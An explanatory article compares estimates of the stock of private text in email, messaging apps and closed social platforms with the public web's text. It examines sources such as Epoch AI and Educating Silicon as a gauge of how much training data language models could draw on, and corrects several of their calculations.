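# How much text is private: estimates of corporate and personal data compared with the public web

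## What is being counted when private text is compared with the public web?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge from text, and most of that text comes from the public web. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and save whatever anyone can open without a password. Common Crawl, a free archive of such pages, supplies most of the large open training sets. The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, projected that developers would be training on the whole stock of public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. People who worry about the supply of training text therefore ask how much private text there is. Crawlers cannot reach email, chat, company documents, private code or databases, where people write a great deal, some of it about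 things that nobody has explained in public.

Estimates of the amount of private text range from about the size of the public web to many millions of times larger. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but more of it comes from people counting different things under the same name.

### Tokens, words and bytes

A token is the unit in which a language model reads text. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually take one token, and rarer words take several. In *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025), for example, "trumpet" takes one token and "flugelhorn" takes four.

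Over long stretches of English the ratio settles down. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of 4 characters, or three-quarters of a word, to the token. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. Villalobos and colleagues measured the ratio on 1,000 random web pages. They found up to 4.4 characters per token and an average word length of 5.5 bytes including the space after it, and 4.4 divided by 5.5 gives 0.8 words per token. (A byte is the basic unit of computer storage. In plain English text one letter, digit or space takes one byte, so characters and bytes are interchangeable here.)

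A 50-word email is about 65 tokens, at 0.75 to 0.8 words per token. At 5.5 bytes per word, it takes up about 275 bytes of plain text.

Two of the best-known counts of the world's email assume that an email is 50 words long, which may be a bit short. In a sample of emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, Villalobos and colleagues found an average of 1,618 characters, or nearly 300 words. Quoted replies and forwarded messages might explain a good part of the difference.

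The ratios also vary with the kind of text. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, averaged 3.4 characters per token on the Enron emails and only 2.5 on computer code. For plain text in general, Villalobos and colleagues use a central value of 4 bytes per token, with a range of 2 to 5. An error of a factor of two is small by the standards of this subject. It is also easy to convert in the wrong direction, as Villalobos and colleagues do once. They turn an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens by multiplying by 0.8 words per token, when they should have divided and got about 7. Their total for instant messages is therefore more than a third too low.

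Measuring in bytes is a much bigger problem, because a file holds more than its text. An email also contains routing headers, formatting code and perhaps a signature with a logo. The closest comparison with a measured overhead is the web page, which is 10 to 20 times the size of its plain text. If the ratio is similar for email, the 275 bytes of text become a message of roughly 3 to 5 kilobytes. Attaching a 3-megabyte photograph would make the message about 10,000 times as large as its text without changing the token count.

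The share of a disk that is text also depends on how much the other data on it has been compressed. *What Is the Content of the World's Technologically Mediated Information and Communication* (Hilbert, 2014) gives maximum compression factors of about 7 for text and 60 for video.

The size of Google's search index in gigabytes is a poor guide to how much text the indexed pages contain, because the index also stores keywords and other signals about each page. Google says the index covers hundreds of billions of pages and takes up well over 100 million gigabytes. Dividing that size by 4 bytes per token gives at least 25 quadrillion tokens, about fifty times Epoch AI's median estimate for the text of the indexed web (the pages that search engines list).

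### Stock and flow

A stock is the amount of text that exists at one moment. A flow is the amount people produce in a period, such as a day or a year. Calculating a stock from a flow requires knowing how long people keep text, which is often the least reliable estimate in the calculation.

In 2024, the blog Educating Silicon estimated how much text exists in the world. It put new email at about half a trillion words a day and, guessing that the average user has five years of it saved, put the stock of saved email at roughly 900 trillion words. A guess of ten years would have doubled the stock. People speak an estimated 1.9 trillion words a day over the phone, more than they write in email and instant messages together, but the stock is close to zero because hardly anyone records calls.

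Comparisons of private and public text can easily confuse a flow, the amount produced in a year, with a stock, the amount that has accumulated. Villalobos and colleagues start from about 100 trillion emails a year, assume that a tenth are unique and that each has 50 words, and reach 625 trillion tokens. They describe this as the same order of magnitude as the stock of text on closed online platforms, although it covers only one year of email. Five years of saved email at that rate would come to about 3,100 trillion tokens.

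*A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories* (Hilbert, 2015) compares eight families of attempts to measure the world's information. Two of them measured different things but coincidentally reached similar totals for 2007. The market-research firm IDC put the "digital universe" at 281 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and Hilbert and a co-author put the world's storage capacity at 295 exabytes. IDC's figure includes flows, such as sent emails and text messages, and uses uncompressed bytes. The other figure covers only storage and assumes the best available compression.

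IDC's more recent headline number, the DataSphere, is also a flow, the total data created, captured, replicated and consumed in a year. Such a flow can be far larger than the amount of data stored. Hilbert calculated in a 2014 paper that broadcasts and telecommunications in 2007 would have filled all the world's storage in about eight weeks.

### Raw, unique and usable text

Raw text is everything in a collection, including copies and junk. Unique text is what remains after deduplication, which removes exact or near copies. Usable text is the part that improves a model when developers train on it.

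For the web, these counts differ widely. Educating Silicon puts raw Common Crawl at 100 trillion tokens or more. FineWeb, a filtered English selection from it, has 15 trillion, and full deduplication would cut that to 3 or 4 trillion. Part of the first drop comes from excluding other languages, which make up more than half of Common Crawl. FineWeb's makers kept many duplicates because they found that removing all of them made the resulting models worse. So usable text can include copies, and there is no single correct order for applying the filters. Villalobos and colleagues, who deduplicate first, think that 10% to 40% of what is left is worth training on.

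Cleaning also shrinks private text, probably by more than it shrinks web text. Educating Silicon starts with about 350 billion emails a day, removes spam and the extra copies created when a message has several recipients, and is left with 11 billion, or 3%. Comparing a raw figure for email with a cleaned figure for the web would therefore overstate the relative amount of email about thirtyfold, even if both figures were accurate.

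A count of unique text depends on whether duplicates are removed within each person's files or across the whole company. If a company emails its safety manual to 10,000 employees, the first method counts 10,000 manuals and the second counts one. Hilbert illustrates how much such choices can matter with two figures for 2000. One group of researchers found that the world produced about 4 exabytes of unique information that year, while another estimated the capacity to store and communicate information at 1,200 exabytes, 300 times as much.

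### Where the public web ends

Counts of text usually sort it into four categories:

| Category | Example | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed web | A Wikipedia article | Anyone, through a search engine |
| Deep web | Most posts on Instagram | Often only people with an account |
| Personal private text | WhatsApp messages between two sisters | The people in the chat |
| Enterprise text | A repair procedure on a factory's internal server | Staff with access |

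These categories overlap. "Deep web" means online content that search engines do not list, while "private" refers to who may open something. A webmail inbox is both. US federal court filings are deep web but not private, since anyone may read them, but the courts' electronic system charges 10 cents a page, which keeps crawlers out. Educating Silicon estimates that these filings hold 2.7 trillion tokens and that downloading them all would cost around a billion dollars. Work email is both enterprise text and part of the world's email, so adding an estimate for companies to an estimate for all email counts it twice.

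A Facebook post that only the writer's friends can see is harder to classify. Meta's *Protect personal information* describes how the writer of each post chooses whether everyone, just friends or some narrower audience can see it. According to an older Facebook help page, posts set to "Public" may appear in search results. A post for friends will not, though several hundred people might be able to read it and Meta has it on its servers. By the test of open access it is private text, personal rather than enterprise, and it is also part of the deep web.

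The published counts do not separate public posts on closed platforms from posts meant for a smaller audience, such as family. Villalobos and colleagues estimate Facebook's text by multiplying the number of users by posts and comments per user, without accounting for audience settings. Their total for closed platforms therefore includes both kinds of post, and using it as a measure of private text would overstate the private part by an unknown amount.

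Meta distinguishes public from private posts by who can see them. It said in *Privacy Matters* (2023) that it had trained its models on publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts and not on people's private ones. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), it announced the same practice for public posts and comments by adults in the EU. Meta does not train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI features, an exception it spelled out in March 2026. Meta can therefore train on public posts that an outside crawler would have difficulty collecting, so text that is out of reach of crawlers may still be available to some developers.

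### Counting up and counting down

There are two ways to estimate the amount of private text. The bottom-up method multiplies the number of users by messages per user and words per message, and then by years of storage if the goal is the total amount stored. For instant messages, Educating Silicon starts with about 200 billion a day across the big apps. It halves this, on the guess that the companies count a group message once for every recipient, and multiplies by 5.85 words per message to get about 0.6 trillion words a day. If three-quarters of the messages survive on some server, and servers hold three years of them, the total stored is a little under 500 trillion words, or 650 trillion tokens. Several of these inputs are guesses, but they concern familiar things, and a reader who thinks three years is too short can change it and recalculate the total.

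The top-down method starts from all the world's data in bytes and multiplies by the share that is text. The total covers things nobody has thought to list, including company systems, but the text share is the method's weak point, and some users of the method leave it out. *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), a proposal from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), compares 180 zettabytes of digitised data of every kind (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes) with a training set of 180 terabytes of text. At 4 bytes per token, 180 zettabytes would be 45 billion trillion tokens. That is more than 20 million times Educating Silicon's bottom-up total of about 2,000 trillion tokens for all the text one could conceivably collect, including private text.

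Counting only the share of storage that holds text narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Hilbert estimated that text made up 20% of the 300 exabytes that the world's storage could hold in 2007, up from 0.25% in 1986. That is 60 exabytes, or 15 million trillion tokens, some 8,000 times Educating Silicon's 2024 figure for all stored email and instant messages. It is also almost twice the blog's estimate of about 8 million trillion tokens for every word that humans have ever spoken. The 60 exabytes therefore cannot have been mostly prose. Hilbert counted every alphanumeric record in every database as text. He also had to infer what was on hard disks from the mix of internet traffic, and he counted the disks' full capacity whether or not they were full.

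## How much text is on the public web?

The best-documented estimate of public text comes from Villalobos and colleagues, who put the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They multiplied the estimated number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of text per page, then converted the bytes into tokens. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages.

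### Counting Google's pages

Google doesn't publish an exact page count, but for any search it reports roughly how many pages match. In *Estimating search engine index size variability* (2016), van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder used these counts to estimate the size of the whole index. Suppose the word "are" appears on half the pages of a fully counted reference collection. If a search engine then reports a million pages containing "are", its index probably holds about two million pages. An estimate from a single word can be misleading, so they averaged the estimates from 28 "pivot words", from very common ones like "and" to rare ones like "reticular".

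They also tested the method on collections of known size. Its estimates were within 1.3% for a fresh sample of web pages from the same directory as the reference collection, and within 4% for the English Wikipedia. For an archive of New York Times articles, it overestimated the size by 126%. Those articles averaged 837 words, against 478 for the reference pages, and a longer text is more likely to contain any given word. The method can therefore work well, but only if the reference collection resembles the collection being measured.

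Villalobos and colleagues used 100 pivot words and took the word frequencies from RefinedWeb, a cleaned set of Common Crawl pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, and 95% of the estimates fell between 100 billion and 1,200 billion. This interval describes how much the estimates vary from word to word. If the words' errors were independent, the average of all 100 estimates would be much more precise than an estimate from a single word.

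The errors are not independent, though. Google estimates its hit counts instead of counting every match, and a change in its method shifts the counts for all words at once, so using more words does not fix the problem. Van den Bosch and colleagues ran their queries daily from March 2006 to January 2015, and their estimates of Google's index varied between less than 2 billion and 49 billion pages. Of the 24 changes that Google announced to its systems in those years, 20 coincided with a jump in the estimates.

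The median of 250 billion pages is also about five times the highest value that van den Bosch and colleagues recorded. Villalobos and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their use of hit counts from Google's programming interface, which reports about twice as many results as the website for the same word. But halving the median to correct for this leaves 125 billion pages, which is still two and a half times the earlier peak.

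One piece of evidence that doesn't depend on hit counts favours the larger number. In October 2023, during the US government's antitrust case against Google, a government lawyer asked Google engineer Pandurang Nayak whether the index had held about 400 billion documents in 2020. "I don't know the specific number, but maybe," Nayak answered, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). This is only a lawyer's figure that a witness did not dispute. If it is right and the other inputs stay the same, the indexed web contains 700 trillion tokens, well inside the published interval.

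Nayak also said that the number of documents had come down for a time, and that he knew of no specific change in the previous three years. That fits the results of the pivot-word method. Van den Bosch and colleagues found no steady growth in the index over nine years, which is odd because the numbers of internet users and Wikipedia pages each grow by 2% or 3% a year.

Villalobos and colleagues suggest several explanations. Between 2% and 16% of links break each year, so old pages may vanish about as fast as new ones appear. Most of the recent growth in internet use has been outside the West, where both Google and Common Crawl may have weaker coverage. Or Google may keep the index at a fixed size to save money, dropping the least valuable pages as better ones appear. Nayak's testimony gives some support to this last explanation. He told the court that a bigger index might just contain more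 junk, and that Google could make room by removing what wasn't good. If Google does limit the index this way, its size partly reflects which pages Google considers worth listing, and a crawler may be able to reach a good deal more text.

### From pages to tokens

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that a web page holds 7,000 bytes of text, based on Common Crawl, where the average rose from about 6,100 bytes in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021. Multiplying by 250 billion pages gives 1.75 petabytes of plain text (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which would fit on about ninety 20-terabyte hard disks. At 4 bytes per token, the indexed web comes to about 440 trillion tokens.

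Multiplying the middle values gives 440 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues published a median of 510 trillion. They ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a value for each input from its range and multiplied the draws, and their formula includes growth of 0% to 10% a year. They do not say how much the simulation and the growth each contributed, but either could account for the difference. Three years of growth at 5% would turn 440 trillion into 506 trillion. The range for bytes per token, 2 to 5, is also lopsided around the middle value of 4. A log-normal curve fitted to that range, the kind they use for their inputs, has its middle at about 3.2 bytes, which would give about 550 trillion tokens without any growth. The gap between 440 and 510 trillion is small compared with the interval.

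A more serious worry is that Common Crawl may not resemble the rest of the web. Villalobos and colleagues assume that it does because its makers intend it to. The Mozilla Foundation, which studied Common Crawl's role in AI, says it is neither the entire web nor a representative sample. Pew Research Center, which drew 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl to look for AI-written text, warns that sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented.

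An unrepresentative sample would distort the estimate by skewing the average page length and the word frequencies. The share of pages in English gives a rough idea of how large the error could be. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, while other surveys put the English share of the web at anywhere from 20% to 59%. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if 20% is right, their total would rise by a factor of at most 2.25, which is smaller than the existing uncertainty about the number of pages.

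Menus, cookie notices and other boilerplate probably cause a bigger error in the other direction. At 4 bytes per token, a 7,000-byte page has 1,750 tokens. But Villalobos and colleagues tokenized 1,000 random pages from RefinedWeb, a dataset with most boilerplate removed, and found an average of about 645 tokens per page. At that length, 250 billion pages would hold about 160 trillion tokens. RefinedWeb also excludes many pages entirely, so its average may not apply to the whole index, but a good part of the 510 trillion tokens is probably boilerplate.

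### Common Crawl and the "whole web"

Villalobos and colleagues give two other totals for text, and people sometimes quote them as if they measured the same thing.

The smaller estimate is 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl, with an interval of 100 trillion to 260 trillion. This matches the result of multiplying the 75 billion distinct web addresses in the archive by 1,750 tokens each. Epoch AI's page about the growth of training sets gives a larger figure, hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, probably because Common Crawl saves many of the same pages again in later crawls. If every saved copy is counted, the archive has more than 250 billion pages (the match with the median for Google's index is a coincidence), which would come to roughly 440 trillion tokens, or 350 trillion words.

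The larger total, 3,100 trillion tokens for the "whole web", is based on statistics about how much people post on the big platforms, not on page counts. Villalobos and colleagues used these statistics to estimate that users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They assumed that the average user has always written the same amount, scaled the 2024 figure by the number of internet users in each earlier year, and added up the years. The resulting total, with an interval of 1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion tokens, equals roughly ten years of uploads at the 2024 rate.

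This calculation does not account for the pages and accounts that are constantly being deleted. It also includes the deep web, so using 3,100 trillion as the size of the public web counts many posts on closed platforms as public and may count some of them again as private. The estimate of 510 trillion for the indexed web is a better measure of the text that anyone can open.

### The effective stock

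In their summary of the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues give Epoch AI's headline estimate of the effective stock of public text as about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They reach this figure by making two adjustments to the raw total of 510 trillion.

The first removes low-quality text. Villalobos and colleagues keep 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text, a range they base on two studies from 2023. In the RefinedWeb study, filtering removed around 30% of the data, in addition to what deduplication removed, and the resulting models beat ones trained on hand-picked collections. Marion and colleagues started with Common Crawl text that standard methods had already cut to 20% of its original size. Their models did best when trained on half of that text, or 10% of the original. Keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens would leave about 100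 trillion.

The second adjustment raises the estimate, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) compared repeated passes over a dataset with the same amount of fresh text, and concluded that repetition can be worth at most 3 to 15 times the original data. Reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make, so Villalobos and colleagues cap the multiplier at 5. A multiplier of about 3 raises the estimate from 100 trillion tokens to the headline figure of 300 trillion.

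The effective stock is a poor number to compare with private text because it measures how much training the public web can support, and it includes the good text about three times. A fair comparison would set raw private text against the 510 trillion tokens, or cleaned private text against roughly 100 trillion.

Estimates of the effective stock have also changed a lot between versions, for reasons unrelated to the size of the web. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that high-quality data had to be about half web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Because curated material is scarce, they estimated a stock of only about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would be using all of it by 2024. The RefinedWeb result then showed that carefully filtered web text could replace the curated material, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Muennighoff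 and colleagues' work on repeating training data raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. The median date for using up the stock moved to 2028. Epoch AI does not appear to have revised the size of the stock since June 2024.

### Checking the estimate against real collections

Nobody has collected all the text that Google lists, but several groups have cleaned large parts of the web and counted the result. Common Crawl is the easiest part to check. Keeping 10% to 40% of its 130 trillion tokens would leave 13 trillion to 52 trillion. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens in English, and Educating Silicon estimates that the other languages in Common Crawl would add 18 trillion of similar quality, for a total of 33 trillion. The largest open multilingual collection has 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Both totals fall within the expected range, which supports the estimate so far.

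It looks less good if every text should count only once. Full deduplication removes about three-quarters of FineWeb, and if the other languages shrink as much, the 33 trillion tokens become about 8 trillion, below the bottom of the range. Villalobos and colleagues count each web address once, but the same text often sits at several addresses. An older survey that van den Bosch and colleagues cite found that about a third of web pages were duplicates. Crawlers also pick up the same text repeatedly over time. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection from German academic websites, 32% of the distinct texts from ordinary web pages turned up in at least two of 26 crawls, and tens of thousands turned up in all 26.

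The most informative recent count comes from Microsoft, which has its own crawler. Microsoft AI (2026) published a technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, a model it trained from scratch, and a web page of the same name summarises the data. Microsoft ended up with about 29 trillion distinct tokens, including 8.1 trillion of general web text, 8.1 trillion of multilingual text, 7.4 trillion of code and 2.7 trillion from PDFs. The rest came from scientific, mathematical and book text.

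That total is less than a third of the roughly 100 trillion tokens of usable text that Epoch AI's inputs imply, but Microsoft respected websites' instructions to crawlers, tried to remove AI-written pages, and thinned out documents that made the same points in different words. A less strict developer could collect more. For all high-quality web text, including pages that Common Crawl has missed, Educating Silicon guesses 60 trillion to 160 trillion tokens, though it calls its own reasoning "extremely crude". The measured collections support a figure in the tens of trillions for distinct, usable public text. A figure of 100 trillion requires extrapolating to pages that nobody outside the search companies has counted.

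Counts of the same kind of text can also differ widely between collectors. Educating Silicon took its figure for public code, 0.78 trillion tokens, from The Stack v2, a dataset meant to cover most public code. Microsoft's collection has 7.4 trillion tokens of code, almost ten times as much. Differences in dates, file types and rules for removing duplicates may explain the gap, but an estimate based on only one of these collections could be off by a factor of about ten.

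Counting only text that is out of copyright or under a permissive licence shrinks the supply much further. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues found about 2 trillion tokens of such text for *Common Corpus* (2026).

### What crawlers miss

Common Crawl mostly collects ordinary web pages. According to Educating Silicon, it misses PDFs and dynamic pages, which a browser has to assemble by running a program. Posts on X (formerly Twitter) are missing for this reason, though many are public.

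PDFs are the easiest of these gaps to measure. *RefinedGAW* contains roughly 230 billion tokens from ordinary pages and 85 billion from PDFs, so the PDFs make it more than a third larger. But universities publish an unusual number of PDFs. In Microsoft's broader crawl, PDFs amount to about a sixth of the general and multilingual web text combined. PDFs also tend to be long. In *RefinedGAW*, 94% of PDF tokens are in documents of at least 2,048 tokens, compared with 81% for ordinary pages. PDFs probably matter more for technical material than their share of the total suggests, because nearly all academic papers are PDFs, but Educating Silicon estimates that all the academic articles ever published total only about 1 trillion tokens.

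The amount of text on dynamic pages is harder to estimate. Google can read many of them, so its page count should include some of this text even where Common Crawl has none. But estimates that assume a dynamic page has as much text as an ordinary one may be wrong, since a forum thread might have much more and a single post much less. There is no good measurement of how much text dynamic pages have on average.

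### How much of it developers already use

Training sets also indicate the supply of text, since they show how much developers have managed to collect and clean. The largest disclosed sets of 2025 and 2026 contain between 25 trillion and 40 trillion tokens.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | spring 2025 | 36 trillion |
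| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | December 2025 | 25 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion, about half of it mixed images and text |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | 2026 | 32 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | June 2026 | 30 trillion |

Most of these numbers come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of openly released models and what their developers have disclosed. The figure for DeepSeek V4 comes from Kili Technology, a company that sells data services. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of the training datasets for their leading models. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, but 23 trillion for the smaller model released with it. The 150 trillion looks like an inference from the computing power used rather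 than a number from OpenAI.

The totals are not strictly comparable because each developer counts tokens with its own tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another language model, describes a training set of 12.5 trillion tokens. The same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers the model's developers tried.

Token counts also overstate how much human text went into training. Developers count a text again each time the model trains on it, and some of the text is synthetic, or written by another model. NVIDIA's 25 trillion tokens include about 2.5 trillion of synthetic text. Arcee's Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, and its developers generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it.

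Villalobos and colleagues projected that the largest training sets would grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, so the projection implies 36 trillion in 2025 and about 86 trillion in 2026. The 2025 figure was almost exactly right. The sets disclosed in 2026 are well under half of 86 trillion, although the leading developers may be using much more than anyone has disclosed.

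Microsoft still had plenty of unused public text after training its model. It trained the model on only a little over half of the general web text that survived cleaning, and on 6% of the multilingual text. But the mathematical text came to only 0.3 trillion distinct tokens, and Microsoft used it more than five times on average.

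## How much text sits in email, messaging apps and closed platforms?

Two estimates cover the text that people write to each other and on social media. One is in an appendix to Villalobos and colleagues' paper on the public web, and Educating Silicon published the other in May 2024. Both multiply a number of users or messages by an average length, and their totals are in the same range as the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web.

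| Tokens | Villalobos and colleagues | Educating Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Instant messages | over 1,000 trillion | 650 trillion |
| Email | 625 trillion | 1,200 trillion |
| Closed platforms | 760 trillion | 190 trillion (Facebook, Weibo and Twitter only) |

The two columns differ by at most a factor of four, which is good agreement for this subject. But some of the agreement is accidental, because several mistakes and differences in assumptions cancel out.

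### Instant messages

Villalobos and colleagues start from 100 billion messages a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. They use an average length of 5.66 words, which Rosenfeld and colleagues (2018) measured on 6 million WhatsApp messages. Because Villalobos and colleagues convert words to tokens incorrectly, they get 4.5 tokens per message instead of about 7, and 165 trillion tokens a year instead of 258 trillion.

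They put the stock at "over a quadrillion" (1,000 trillion) tokens but don't say how many years of writing that covers. People would need about six years to write that much at their original rate, or about four at the corrected rate. If they meant six years, the corrected stock is nearly 1,600 trillion tokens.

Educating Silicon's count of 200 billion messages a day consists of 140 billion on Meta's apps, 45 billion on WeChat, 8 billion on Apple's iMessage and 4 or 5 billion on Snapchat. It leaves out about 23 billion ordinary text messages because most seem to be automated or marketing. The blog halves the total because Meta's share works out to 40 messages per user per day, which seems too many for people to send.

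That leaves 100 billion messages a day. Villalobos and colleagues use the same number, but they took it from a 2020 figure for Meta's apps and did not halve it. At 5.85 words per message, the blog's estimate is about 285 trillion tokens a year, about 10% more than the corrected 258 trillion. The blog's stock is smaller because storing three-quarters of messages for three years is equivalent to storing all of them for two and a quarter years.

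The halving probably moves the estimate in the right direction. NDTV, an Indian news outlet, reported in 2020 that WhatsApp alone "delivers" close to 100 billion messages a day, and a group message is delivered to every member. Halving the corrected figure from Villalobos and colleagues gives 129 trillion tokens a year, or nearly 800 trillion over six years. Their conversion mistake made the stock too small and counting group messages several times made it too large, so the two errors roughly cancel.

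More recent volumes are hard to find, but they would not change these totals much. *WhatsApp, quanti messaggi si inviano ogni giorno* (2026), an article on the Italian website veb.it, reports that Meta last gave an official daily figure for WhatsApp in October 2020 and that the 140 to 150 billion now quoted are industry estimates. These may be Meta's 2023 figure for all its apps, wrongly attributed to WhatsApp. Replacing 140 billion with 150 billion in the blog's calculation raises the stock by only about 5%.

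The newest first-hand figure is a peak rate. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that WhatsApp users sent 30 million messages a second during the World Cup final. At that rate they would send 2.6 trillion messages in a day, whereas 150 billion a day is an average of only 1.7 million a second. We can't estimate a daily total from the peak without knowing how far it exceeded the average rate.

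How long people keep their messages matters more. One couple described in The New Yorker's *How WhatsApp Took Over the Global Conversation* had exchanged some 54,000 WhatsApp messages over eleven years and could evidently still count them. This is only one anecdote, but it is a reason to try the blog's calculation without the three-year limit. People sent far fewer messages in the past, so ten years of messages can't be counted at today's rate. veb.it gives about 30 billion a day on WhatsApp for 2015, 65 billion for 2018 and 100 billion for 2020. If volume grew linearly between these points and then to 140 billion in 2024, the ten years from 2015 add up to a little over six years at the 2024 rate. If the other apps grew similarly and nobody deleted anything, the stored messages would total about 1,800 trillion tokens. If a quarter of the messages are gone, the total would be about 1,300 trillion,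 twice the blog's figure.

### Email

In the table at the start, the email estimate from the blog Educating Silicon is about twice as large as the one from Villalobos and colleagues, but it covers five years of email rather than one. Per year, it is less than half as large.

| Step | Villalobos and colleagues | Educating Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Emails per day | about 275 billion | 350 billion |
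| Removed as spam or copies | 90% | 97% |
| Unique emails per day | 27 billion | 11 billion |
| Words per email | 50 | 50 |
| Tokens per year | 625 trillion | about 240 trillion |
| Years included | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 625 trillion tokens | 1,200 trillion tokens |

Over the same five years, the first count would come to 3,100 trillion tokens, about 2.6 times the second, and nearly all of that difference comes from how much email they discard. (For email, Villalobos and colleagues convert words to tokens in the right direction.)

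Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% of emails are unique, because most are newsletters, advertisements and other mass mailings. They call this conservative. The blog Educating Silicon cites estimates that 50% to 85% of email is spam, removes the highest share, and then removes three-quarters of the rest as extra copies. It makes an error in the first step, because removing 85% of 350 billion emails leaves about 52 billion, not the 45 billion it gives, which is 15% of 300 billion. Without this error and some later rounding, its estimate of the stock would be about 1,600 trillion tokens.

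A bigger question is whether the 350 billion includes much spam. The blog could trace the number only to a small consultancy's report with no stated method. The most likely source is the Radicati Group, a market-research firm whose figures Villalobos and colleagues also use. In its *Email Statistics Report, 2015-2019* (2015), the average business user receives 88 emails a day and sends 34, and the firm adds the two to get 122. An email to one colleague therefore counts twice, once when sent and once when received. An email to three colleagues counts four times, and removing the extra copies would cut the count by three-quarters, as the blog assumed.

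The same report suggests that cutting 85% of emails as spam probably removes mostly legitimate mail. Only 12 of the 88 received emails are spam, because The Radicati Group counts only spam that gets past the filters, and even those 12 include newsletters. Dividing the firm's total of 112.5 billion business emails a day by 122 emails per user gives about 920 million business users. That is plausible, so the firm probably built its total from the per-user figures. If so, the total already excludes the spam that filters blocked.

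Even for unfiltered email, a spam share of 85% now looks too high. The security company Kaspersky (2026) found that 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 was spam, based on data from its own products. With that share, the blog's method would give 48 billion unique emails a day and a stock of about 5,900 trillion tokens, nearly five times the published figure.

Counting only the emails that people send avoids the question of spam. In 2015, 920 million business users sending 34 emails each would have sent 31 billion a day, almost three times the blog's 11 billion for everyone in 2024 and close to the 27 billion of Villalobos and colleagues. But 34 a day seems high for an average, and some of those emails are surely automatic. The blog's figure works out at about two a day for each internet user, which is believable. The true number could be anywhere between 11 billion and 31 billion a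 day. Business email makes up a large part of it, so any count of the text companies hold will include much of the same text.

The Radicati Group's *Email Statistics Report, 2024-2028* (2024) has the most recent volume figures, forecasting 376.4 billion emails a day for 2025 and 392.5 billion for 2026. With the 2026 figure, Villalobos and colleagues' assumptions give about 900 trillion tokens a year, or 4,500 trillion over five years. The blog's assumptions, with the slip corrected and no rounding, give about 1,800 trillion.

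The extra precision is doubtful. The Radicati Group's *Email Statistics Report, 2018-2022* (2018) forecast 306.4 billion emails a day for 2020. The firm's *Email Statistics Report, 2020-2024* (2020) gave the same figure for 2020 and forecast 361.6 billion for 2024. The 2024 edition repeats the 361.6 billion, and its number of email users for 2024 also matches the old forecast to the last digit, even though a pandemic had sent a large part of the world's office workers home in the meantime. Forecasts don't normally come true to four significant figures, so the firm seems to have extended an old curve rather than measured again. This is hard to check because the firm keeps its methods confidential.

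The firm did revise its forecasts before that. In 2015 it expected 246.5 billion emails a day in 2019, and by 2018 it had raised that to 293.6 billion, about a fifth more. An error of that size would still matter less than the assumptions about spam or how long people keep email.

Nobody has measured how many years of email people keep. Educating Silicon guesses five, though it notes that Gmail is 20 years old and that some people have decades of email. It estimates that Gmail holds around 400 trillion tokens, a third of its worldwide total for email.

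The assumed length of an email could have the largest effect on these estimates. Educating Silicon justifies its figure of 50 words partly by citing the Enron emails, but using the Enron average of nearly 300 words would multiply every email total here by nearly six. An average well below 300 makes sense because a count of unique text should exclude quoted replies, but it is unclear whether the right number is 50 or 100.

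### Closed platforms

For social media, Villalobos and colleagues extrapolate from four platforms to the rest. They divide the estimated amount of text on each platform by its share of the world's web traffic, which assumes that every site has text in proportion to its visits. Facebook gets 3.6% of traffic and holds an estimated 100 trillion tokens, so the total would be 100 trillion divided by 0.036, or about 2,800 trillion, which they round up to 3,000 trillion.

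They do the same for Instagram, Twitter (now X) and Reddit, then take the geometric mean of the four results (the fourth root of their product), which gives 760 trillion tokens. However, the stated inputs do not produce the stated outputs, as the recalculated columns show.

| Platform | Stock, published | Stock, recalculated | Traffic share | Scaled up, published | Scaled up, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
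| Facebook | 100 trillion | 68 trillion | 3.6% | 3,000 trillion | 1,900 trillion |
| Instagram | 8 trillion | 4 trillion | 1.5% | 580 trillion | 280 trillion |
| Twitter | 17 trillion | 12 trillion | 1.3% | 1,370 trillion | 920 trillion |
| Reddit | 0.6 trillion | 0.03 trillion | 0.44% | 140 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Geometric mean | | | | 760 trillion | 250 trillion |

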